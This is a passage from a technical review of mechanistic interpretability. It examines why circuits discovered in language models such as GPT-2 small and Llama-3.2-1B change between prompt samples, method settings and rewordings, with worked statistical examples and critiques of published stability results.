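where PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ. They assume that the same graph holds in every environment and that only a few of the mechanisms differ between environments. Take altitude as a cause of temperature. Two countries with different terrain have different distributions of altitude, but the way temperature depends on altitude may be the same in both. Someone who drew the arrow from temperature to altitude would find that both of their supposed mechanisms differ between the countries. Perry and colleagues prove that, for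 two variables and under their assumptions, a change in exactly one mechanism reveals the direction of the arrow. A shift in the data thus helps to find the right graph.

A neural network meets the assumption of stable mechanisms even better than the outside world does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer as a causal model in which the prompt is an external variable and every activation is a fixed function of earlier ones. New prompts change only the distribution of the external variable. The functions and the full graph stay the same, and researchers know the graph from the architecture.

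A circuit, however, contains only part of that full graph. In the models of Perry and colleagues, an arrow means that one variable directly causes another, however weakly, whereas an edge in a circuit means that an average effect exceeded a cut-off in one population of prompts. A circuit can therefore gain or lose edges while every mechanism stays the same, so a difference between two circuits does not show that any mechanism has changed.

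### Near ties

Two edges with similar average effects can swap ranks by chance. Suppose there is room for only one of two edges, whose true average scores are 1.00 and 0.97. Each score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other. Over n prompts, the difference between the two sample means has an expected value of 0.03 and a standard error of

√(0.5² + 0.5²) / √n ≈ 0.71 / √n.

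With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.071, more than twice the true difference, and the weaker edge appears stronger in about 34% of samples. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.022, and the weaker edge appears stronger in about 9% of samples.

A standard deviation of half the mean is realistic, because Méloux and colleagues measured roughly this much variation in exact patching scores in GPT-2 small. Independence is less realistic, because some prompts probably raise the scores of many edges at once. Variation that two edges share cancels out when we compare them. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the error rate for 100 prompts falls from 34% to about 17%.

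How much a graph changes depends on how many edges have scores near the cut-off. If many do, two samples can yield noticeably different graphs, but the difference in faithfulness should usually be small, because the edges that replace one another have nearly the same effect.

### Mixed mechanisms

A change in the mix of prompts can also change an average. Suppose a dataset contains two wordings of the same task, A and B. Edge a matters only for wording A, edge b only for wording B, and edge c for both.

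| Edge | Score on A | Score on B | Average with 55% A | Average with 45% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A method that keeps the top two edges returns {c, a} when 55% of the prompts have wording A and {c, b} when 45% do. The two circuits share one of three distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 1/3, even though the model processes each prompt the same way in both cases. A larger sample would not remove the difference, because the population averages differ. Both circuits are also incomplete. For example, {c, a} omits edge b, which the model uses on 45% of the prompts from which researchers derived that circuit.

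Random sampling can produce the same swap. If 55% of the population uses wording A and the rest uses wording B, B will be in the majority in about 13% of random samples of 100 prompts. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of prompts with each wording, but only if they know which differences in wording affect the model's computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which circuits for single IOI prompts formed distinct families, so even a standard dataset may mix prompts that have different circuits.

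Feature graphs are probably more prone to this problem than graphs of attention heads. Most features are inactive on most prompt pairs, and so score zero. Their scores may therefore resemble those of a and b more than those of c.

### Gradient approximations

Edge attribution patching (EAP) relies on the slope at the clean prompt, so its estimates can change abruptly between similar inputs even if the true effects barely change.

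In the earlier example, the loss is L(z) = max(0, 1 − z), and z is 0 on the counterfactual prompt. If z is 0.9 on the clean prompt, patching raises the loss from 0.1 to 1, so the true effect is 0.9. The slope is −1, so EAP also gives 0.9. If slightly different wording raises z on the clean prompt to 1.1, the true effect rises to 1.0, but the slope is now zero, so EAP gives a score of 0 and the edge disappears from the graph.

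A component can behave like this when it is saturated, for example when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token. EAP-IG is much less sensitive. Assuming that z changes in equal steps, EAP-IG with five points between the two prompts gives 0.90 for the original wording and 0.88 for the new one. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores varied more from prompt to prompt, relative to their mean, than exact patching scores did. The approximation therefore also makes near ties harder to resolve.

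### A different counterfactual

μ_e is an average over pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts, so changing the counterfactuals can change it even if all the clean prompts stay the same. In the earlier IOI example, the heads that help to detect the repeated name dropped in the ranking when the counterfactual only swapped the two names. Researchers who change the counterfactual are asking a different question about the same sentence, so a different graph may be correct.

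Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the counterfactual in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings to produce x_corr, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Weak noise reveals which components respond to slight deviations in the input, which may differ from those that respond to large ones.

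Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery for the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A little under half yielded a circuit. The specific combination of ablation method and counterfactual type accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size. These results concern one model and one task, but they suggest that changing the counterfactual can easily hide the effect of changing the clean prompts.

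A study that moves from templates to natural text usually needs a new kind of counterfactual as well, because a rule for replacing the second name in an IOI sentence doesn't apply to a sentence without names.

### Interchangeable paths and backup heads

Sometimes a network contains two paths that do the same job, and a discovery method keeps only one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with logic gates, classifying the connections into a node B by how the senders A₁ and A₂ combine. In an AND gate, B needs both senders; in an OR gate, either is enough; and in an ADDER gate, their contributions add up.

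Chen and colleagues call ordinary patching "noising". They call the reverse "denoising", which means inserting a clean value into a run on the counterfactual prompt. In the ideal case, the gates respond as follows.

| Gate | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B switches off | No effect |
| OR | No effect | B switches on |
| ADDER | B loses that sender's share | B gains that sender's share |

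Most discovery methods rely on noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. A method that scores each edge separately, like EAP, gives both senders a score of zero and misses the gate entirely. A greedy method such as ACDC removes one sender and then has to keep the other. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate, which can be any of them. A network with ten OR gates of two senders each would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits, all equally small and faithful.

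In real networks the redundancy is imperfect, so small differences between datasets can determine which path stays in the graph. Suppose ACDC has a threshold of 0.01 and tests A₁ before A₂. On one dataset, removing A₁ raises the KL divergence by 0.009, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep A₂ because no other path remains. On another dataset, removing A₁ raises the divergence by 0.011, so ACDC keeps A₁ and can then remove A₂. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* proposes this explanation for its finding that circuits in Pythia models differed with word frequency but were largely interchangeable.

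Redundancy of this kind is common enough in language models to affect such measurements. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are one example. McGrath and colleagues studied a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect.

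To measure how much later layers compensate when a layer is removed, McGrath and colleagues compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely token while all other layers stay fixed. The total effect also includes the response of later layers. If a layer has a direct effect of 2.0 and later layers make up for 70% of the loss, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss on average. Part of this came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token but lowered it less when it had already fallen. A large direct effect with a small total effect can therefore mean either that later layers replaced the lost contribution or that they suppressed the token less.

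Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the backup effect in a model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause, at least in that model. They tested whole layers, not individual heads, and left open whether the same heads serve as backups in different contexts. If the backup heads differ between contexts, a change in the inputs could also change which path looks redundant.

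### Counting the valid circuits in a small network

Nobody can check how many different circuits in a large model would explain a behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They ask whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. An explanation is non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria equally well, however much data there is.

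Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They listed every possible circuit, ran each as a separate network with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

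They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to its location in the network. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

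When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

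These counts probably overstate the number of different explanations. Valid circuits did not have to be minimal, so a circuit with one superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. The search also tested circuits by removing the rest of the network, whereas most studies of transformers patch the rest with counterfactual values. But the search found perfect matches for two different algorithms, so some of the explanations differ by more than superfluous connections.

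One reply to this result, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. This is reasonable for inputs that researchers have tested. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from noise, and all the valid circuits give the same outputs for them. But nobody can test a language model on every prompt, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on new data. The pragmatic view is therefore weakest when someone wants to apply a circuit to unfamiliar inputs.

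Another reply is to choose the best of the valid explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes simplicity, fruitfulness and "hard-to-varyness" as the most important criteria. An explanation is hard to vary if its details can't change without spoiling it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to dismiss a completely different candidate just because it has one more node. Simplicity also can't decide between two identical paths in an OR gate, since neither is simpler.

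Méloux and colleagues consider causal abstraction more promising. It is a stricter framework, in which the explanation has to account for all the states of the network. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them may be arbitrarily complex. The framework therefore needs a further assumption about how networks encode information, such as that they encode it linearly. Feature graphs usually rely on that assumption, but it does not guarantee a unique set of features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that SAE features can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable.

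Transformers trained on large amounts of text may behave differently from tiny networks trained on logic gates. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

It is also uncertain whether the circuits that researchers find in practice are interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale compared circuits from his different settings and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. However, a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Such circuits are poor explanations, so their disagreement is weak evidence that equally good circuits differ. Better evidence is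 that kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, some of which were right on 95% of prompts, which suggests that they were not fully equivalent. The comparison was mostly between circuits from different analysis settings, so it does not show whether circuits from different inputs are interchangeable when the settings stay the same.

### Telling the causes apart

Sampling noise and non-identifiability can both yield different graphs from similar data, but more data reduces only sampling noise. With enough prompts, the edge with a score of 1.00 will almost always rank above the one with 0.97, but no number of prompts can determine which of two equally good paths through an OR gate is the right one.

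Méloux and colleagues (2026) therefore regard unstable circuits as consistent with non-identifiability but not as proof of it. A stable circuit also doesn't prove that the explanation is unique. If ACDC always tests A₁ first and the effect of removing it is always below the threshold, ACDC will return the circuit with A₂ every time, even though the circuit with A₁ would be just as faithful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that many models fit the same data, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, and the remedy is to use more targeted interventions. OR gates are an example of overdetermination. Denoising can reveal both paths, and including both in the circuit avoids an arbitrary choice between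 them.

Each of the five causes calls for a different test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Near ties | Repeat discovery with more prompts from the same distribution | The overlap between graphs rises as the samples grow |
| Mixed mechanisms | Run discovery separately for each wording | Each wording has its own stable graph, which works less well on the other wording |
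| Gradient approximation | Recalculate the scores of the disputed edges by exact patching | The exact scores are similar on both sets of inputs |
| Different counterfactual | Keep the clean prompts and change only the counterfactual | The graph changes in the same way |
| Interchangeable paths | Patch the disputed edges one at a time, then together | The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects |

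The test for interchangeable paths is practical only for a short list of edges. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, too many to patch one by one. But if two graphs differ in 20 edges, there are only 190 pairs to test.

Several causes can act at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. The evidence that the network's computation really differs is strongest when the graphs still differ with large samples, exact patching and the same kind of counterfactual, and when each graph performs clearly worse on the other's inputs even after researchers add the redundant paths.

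## Repeating the discovery on new samples from the same distribution

The simplest way to test a circuit is to draw a second set of prompts from the same source, run the same algorithm with the same settings and compare the two graphs. Any claim that a shift in the inputs changed the circuit needs this comparison as a baseline. If two samples of ordinary IOI sentences yield circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.6, then an index of 0.6 between the circuits for ordinary and reworded sentences is no evidence that the rewording changed the circuit.

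Solving the earlier formula for the Jaccard index J gives the share r of edges that differ between two circuits of equal size:

r = (1 − J) / (1 + J).

An index of 0.6 means that a quarter of the edges differ, and 0.8 means a ninth. If sampling noise is the only cause, this fraction should fall roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, because the edges that enter or leave the graph are mostly those whose average effects lie within about one standard error of the cut-off, and the standard error shrinks at that rate. An index of 0.6 with 250 prompts should then rise to about 0.78 with 1,000 and 0.88 with 4,000. If it levels off well below 1, there must be another cause, such as interchangeable paths.

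### Variation between single prompts

The most detailed study of this kind is the 2026 variance analysis by Méloux and colleagues. They first measured how much an individual edge's score varies across prompts in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). This was often close to 0.5 for exact patching scores and often above 1 for EAP scores. The EAP scores varied less in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

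Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding a stable circuit from a finite sample is precarious. Variation between prompts isn't enough to show this, because circuits depend on averages over prompts. With 400 prompts, the standard error is only 2.5% of the average if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 5% if it is 1. Averages this precise give unstable circuits only if many of them are close to the cut-off.

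Such variation also arises when the network uses different mechanisms on different prompts. An edge with an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest has a coefficient of variation of 1, even if every score is correct.

### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole discovery process with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks, and varied the data in three ways. For the bootstrap, they built 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. They also drew new datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts.

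The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. The separate results in the next table make this inference doubtful. Each cell gives the mean Jaccard index, followed in brackets by the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

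| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
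| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | not run |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | not run |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | not run |

The three averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations that all three conditions share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Paraphrases average slightly higher than new datasets only because of one case, Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Without it, the averages are 0.81 for new datasets and 0.79 for paraphrases. On IOI, the two conditions give nearly the same result. So these results give no evidence that paraphrasing makes circuits more or less alike than drawing new prompts does. Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits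 from paraphrased datasets only with one another, not with the circuit for the original wording.

The low bootstrap figures are harder to explain. A bootstrap sample and a new sample of the same size have about the same sampling error, so circuits should overlap about equally in both conditions. But for IOI in GPT-2 small, about 20% of the edges differed between bootstrap circuits and only 6% between circuits from new datasets. Sample size alone could explain this gap only if the new datasets were nearly ten times as large. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 0.66 in one condition and 0.15 in the other, which suggests that the prompts or the circuits also differed in some other way. The bootstrap figure is therefore a poor baseline for the paraphrase figure, and the new-dataset figure is a better one.

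Some of the circuits were also tiny, with between 3 and 33 edges in a comparison of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Replacing a single edge in a circuit this small lowers the index considerably. A difference in size also lowers it. If a three-edge circuit lies entirely within a seven-edge circuit, their index is only 0.43, although the two may rank the edges identically.

A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts is a poor explanation of the model, so its instability matters little. Instability is more informative when the circuit error is low. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits from bootstrap samples matched the model on 89% of prompts, but a fifth of their edges differed between samples. The Greater-Than circuits in the two Llama models matched on 79% of prompts, and 40 to 50% of their edges differed.

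On the agreement task, by contrast, the Llama circuits were fairly stable but gave a different answer from the model on about three quarters of the prompts. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on this task may be an artefact, because the listed KL divergence between circuit and model is 0, which would normally rule out the listed circuit error of 0.08. Excluding this case lowers the bootstrap average from 0.56 to 0.50.

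Méloux and colleagues also report that circuits are less stable in larger models. For IOI, the bootstrap results show this clearly, with an index of 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.34 to 0.39 for the Llama models. Most of the difference disappears with new datasets, where the index was 0.88 for GPT-2 small and 0.76 to 0.86 for the Llama models. Two models of about a billion parameters and one a tenth that size are also limited evidence for a trend.

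### Settings and samples compared

The choice of settings can change a circuit more than a new sample does. Méloux and colleagues tested seven combinations of settings on the same data in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On Greater-Than, a circuit of 28 edges and one of 10 edges shared three edges (Jaccard index 0.086). The settings for these two circuits differed in how scores were combined across prompts and how activations were replaced. On IOI, two variants of the algorithm produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared one edge.

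The two Greater-Than circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. Interchangeable circuits would have similar errors, but so would circuits that do little on their own. The second explanation is probably the right one for IOI, where five of the seven combinations had an error of exactly 0.69 even though their circuits differed greatly in content and ranged from 3 to 12 edges. Similar errors are therefore evidence of interchangeable circuits only if the circuits perform well.

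Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small by varying both settings and samples. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. Ninety-four appeared in at least 30% of them, and seven in more than 70%. Five of those seven connect MLP blocks to one another or to the output. The circuits may therefore have a small stable core and a changing periphery. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but an unweighted Jaccard index can't reveal such a structure.

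The noise experiment from the previous section adds another source of variation, because each draw of noise gives a different counterfactual. Resampling the clean prompts with the noise fixed would miss this variation.

### Conductance instead of integrated gradients

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace part of the instability to EAP-IG's formula. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), takes about as much compute as EAP-IG.

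Both methods follow the response of the metric M to an activation a on the straight line from the counterfactual prompt x₀ to the clean prompt x₁. With α as the position on this line, from 0 to 1, the scores are

integrated gradients: [a(x₁) − a(x₀)] · ∫ (∂M/∂a) dα

conductance: ∫ (∂M/∂a) da.

In practice, the computer divides the line into K steps with end points x⁰, x¹, …, xᴷ. Integrated gradients then take the form of the EAP-IG score given earlier, and conductance becomes

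Σₖ ∂M/∂a(xᵏ) · [a(xᵏ⁺¹) − a(xᵏ)],

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. Integrated gradients give every slope the same weight. Conductance weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. If the activation moves in equal steps, as in the earlier example of EAP-IG, the two scores are identical. But most activations are nonlinear functions of the input. They may hardly move for most of the line and then change quickly, and integrated gradients give too much weight to slopes at points where almost nothing happens.

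Wu and colleagues justify the change with a property they call additive order preservation. Suppose a function is a sum of branches, F = f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + …, as the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. Patching one branch changes F by the change in that branch, Δf. A score has the property if it always ranks the branches by the size of Δf. EAP-IG and CEAP select the edges with the highest absolute scores, so they still select the right edges if every score is wrong by the same factor, but they may select the wrong ones if the scores reverse the order of two edges.

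Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has this property and integrated gradients do not. Conductance has it because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a branch's slope over the change in its own activation gives Δf.

Integrated gradients can rank two branches in the wrong order. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1. The first branch has y₁ = x and f₁ = y₁, and the second has y₂ = x² and f₂ = 1.2·y₂². Their true effects are 1 and 1.2. The slope of f₂ with respect to y₂ is 2.4·y₂ = 2.4·x², which averages 0.8 over the path. Integrated gradients multiply this average by the total change in y₂, which is 1, so the second branch scores 0.8 and ranks below the first, which scores 1. Conductance gives the second branch the correct score of 1.2.

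The guarantee holds for the exact integral, but an approximation with too few steps can get the order wrong. In the same example, conductance gives the second branch 0.88 with five steps, which is below 1, and 1.04 with ten. The proof also assumes that the branches' effects add, so it doesn't apply to OR gates, where the effect of one sender depends on the other. Wu and colleagues accept that the property is a minimal requirement.

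The theorem also covers only one pair of prompts at a time. Scores can be correct for every pair and still vary widely between pairs, as the exact patching scores do, so experiments are needed to tell whether CEAP gives more stable circuits across samples.

Wu and colleagues generated about 10,000 prompts for each of the three tasks that Méloux and colleagues had used. They drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, found a circuit for each and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for a range of circuit sizes in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Because they had found that models use different circuits for different templates, they also treated each template separately, which rules out one source of mixed mechanisms.

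According to the abstract, CEAP substantially reduces variance, but the results are more mixed. CEAP's overlaps were "higher than, or at least on par with" those of EAP-IG. The two methods had comparable faithfulness, so CEAP did not become more stable by selecting irrelevant edges. However, the comparison used only four subsamples, and the six overlap indices are not independent because each circuit is used in three of them. CEAP can also remove only the variation that comes from approximating the patching effect. The variation that Méloux and colleagues measured in the exact scores would remain even if the approximation were perfect.

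### Stability and sample size

The clearest evidence on sample size comes from image classifiers. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. For each of ten kinds of object, such as a church or a parachute, they used an adaptation of ACDC to search for the edges the model needs to recognise it. The counterfactual was the same photograph with the object cut out and the gap filled with plausible background.

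Each class had 20 circuits, each found from a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the edges (presumably of those that appeared at least once) were present in 90 to 100% of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were much less stable than others, which fits the result in GPT-2 small, where the most frequent edges mostly involve MLP blocks.

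Żukowska and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images. The overlap increased steadily with the number of images, as expected if the mismatches came from sampling noise.

Żukowska and colleagues nevertheless interpret the imperfect overlap as genuine redundancy. Their results on sample size weaken this interpretation, because the overlap is still rising at 128 images, so the remaining mismatch is partly due to small samples. By the 1/√n rule, an index of 0.7 at 128 images would become about 0.84 at 512. Redundancy would be the better explanation if the index stopped rising before 512 images. A sequential algorithm may also amplify small differences, since each removal affects the next decision. They mention this effect, which might slow convergence even in a model without redundant paths.

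### Circuits for single prompts

The smallest possible sample is a single prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. Each circuit consists of the top-scoring K% of heads and MLP blocks. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, covers seven models with up to 8 billion parameters.

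To measure consistency, they collect all components that appear in at least P% of the single-prompt circuits in a set S. If Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, then

reuse@P = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

With K = 10 and P = 97, reuse was between 40 and 70% for most tasks and models, so about half of each circuit consisted of components shared by nearly all of the task's prompts. On addition, removing these components usually reduced the model's accuracy far more than removing a random set of the same size.

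Components overlap more by chance than edges do, so this result is hard to compare with that for the edge circuits of Méloux and colleagues, even though it looks much more stable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits at K = 10 have 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least about 0.85.

Li and Subramani also tested specificity, or whether circuits matter more for their own task than for others. In most models, they did not. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, and removing other tasks' circuits lowered it by the same amount on average. For the hard science questions, the drops were 41% and 40%. The Gemma models were a partial exception. On the colour task, the instruction-tuned version lost 68% with the task's own circuit removed and 42%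 with other circuits removed. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the Jaccard index between circuits for different tasks was typically 0.46 to 0.89, compared with about 0.05 for random circuits of the same size.

Components may therefore recur because the model needs them for almost everything. Public training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B support this view. Reuse was highest within roughly the first 76 billion training tokens, at 50 to 60% for all tasks, even though the model was still close to guessing on most of them, so high consistency doesn't require a mechanism that solves the task. Reuse on addition later fell to 7–22%.

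Smaller units give nearly the opposite result. In a revised version of the study, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and compared components, individual MLP neurons and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They lowered the threshold for recurrence to half of the prompts. The specificity gap in the table is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by removing other tasks' circuits, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

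| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Circuits of neurons or features are much more specific to their task, but they change from one prompt to the next. On IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the circuits, but removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Averaging over many prompts could therefore favour features that represent the wording over those that produce the answer. The comparison covers one model with 2.6 billion parameters and feature graphs from a single family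 of SAEs.

### Limits of repeated sampling

In these language experiments, "the same distribution" mostly means the output of a program with a limited set of templates, word lists and rules for making counterfactuals. A new sample changes which names or numbers appear, and perhaps how often each template occurs. Even a Jaccard index of 1 would show only that the graph does not depend on which examples were drawn, because a circuit that relies on an accidental feature of the template would pass the test every time.

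A low index also doesn't show whether the circuits behave differently. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B, about 40% of the edges differed between bootstrap circuits, while the circuit error varied by only about two percentage points around its mean of 21%. Despite their similar average error, the circuits may have failed on different prompts. A prompt-by-prompt comparison, like Mahale's, would show whether they did.

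Resampling is most useful when researchers apply it to both distributions being compared. Suppose that circuits from different samples of wording A have an average index of 0.75 with one another, and those for wording B average 0.70. If circuits for A and B have an index of 0.72 with each other, the difference in wording has no visible effect on the graph. If the index is 0.40, sampling noise is unlikely to be the explanation, provided that the sample sizes, settings and circuit sizes are the same. For graphs of heads and MLP blocks, researchers should also make a comparison with an unrelated task, because Li and Subramani's results suggest that an index of 0.7 may reflect only the components that the model uses for everything.

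## Rewording the prompts while the task stays the same

Researchers can change the prompt templates, which repeated sampling keeps fixed, to find out whether a model uses a circuit for the task in general or only for one phrasing of it.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small as a simple procedure that finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and copies the other one. In an early study of this kind, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences where this procedure should fail. In their DoubleIO variant, both names occur twice, and in TripleIO the indirect object occurs three times, so repetition no longer shows which name to suppress. The circuit still favoured the correct name, which Nainani and colleagues attribute to a mechanism they call S2 Hacking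 (S2 is the second mention of the subject). On the variants, the model reused all the components of the original circuit and only added some input edges.

The same head can pass on different information in two circuits, so a shared component doesn't necessarily do the same thing in both. Later studies that compare single edges, or the signals that travel along them, find larger differences between wordings.

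### A separate circuit for every prompt

Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from several templates of the same task and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They made the circuits large enough that faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Noise in the single-prompt scores can't explain the low overlap between groups, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

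In agreement tasks, some changes in wording seem to activate different circuits, but most don't. Wu and colleagues used 15 forms of agreement template, each with a singular and a plural version, and the circuits fell into only two clearly separate groups. Their conclusion that different templates activate different circuits therefore seems too broad for agreement.

The position of the noun that the verb agrees with may explain the groups. In some templates, such as "The teacher next to the parents", that noun comes early, while in others, such as "The teachers that the parent", it is the last word of the prompt. The counterfactual changes this noun in both cases. Attention heads have to carry an early noun's number to the end of the prompt, but the number is already there when the noun comes last. The two kinds of template would therefore need different edges even if the model had only one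 way of matching verbs to nouns. An example from Wu and colleagues fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The circuits for one sentence of each kind had a Jaccard index of only 0.13, and the circuit for the early-noun sentence favoured the wrong verb form on the other sentence.

The results were similar for IOI and Greater-Than, and for Pythia-160M, but some of them are weaker evidence about wording. For IOI in GPT-2 small, average unfaithfulness remained above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total. The Greater-Than prompts differ only in their nouns and years, so rewording can't explain any groups among their circuits.

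Wu and colleagues think of a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with one algorithm. They therefore conclude from these results that a model that uses different circuits for different templates must contain redundant algorithms. They also conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers the whole task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

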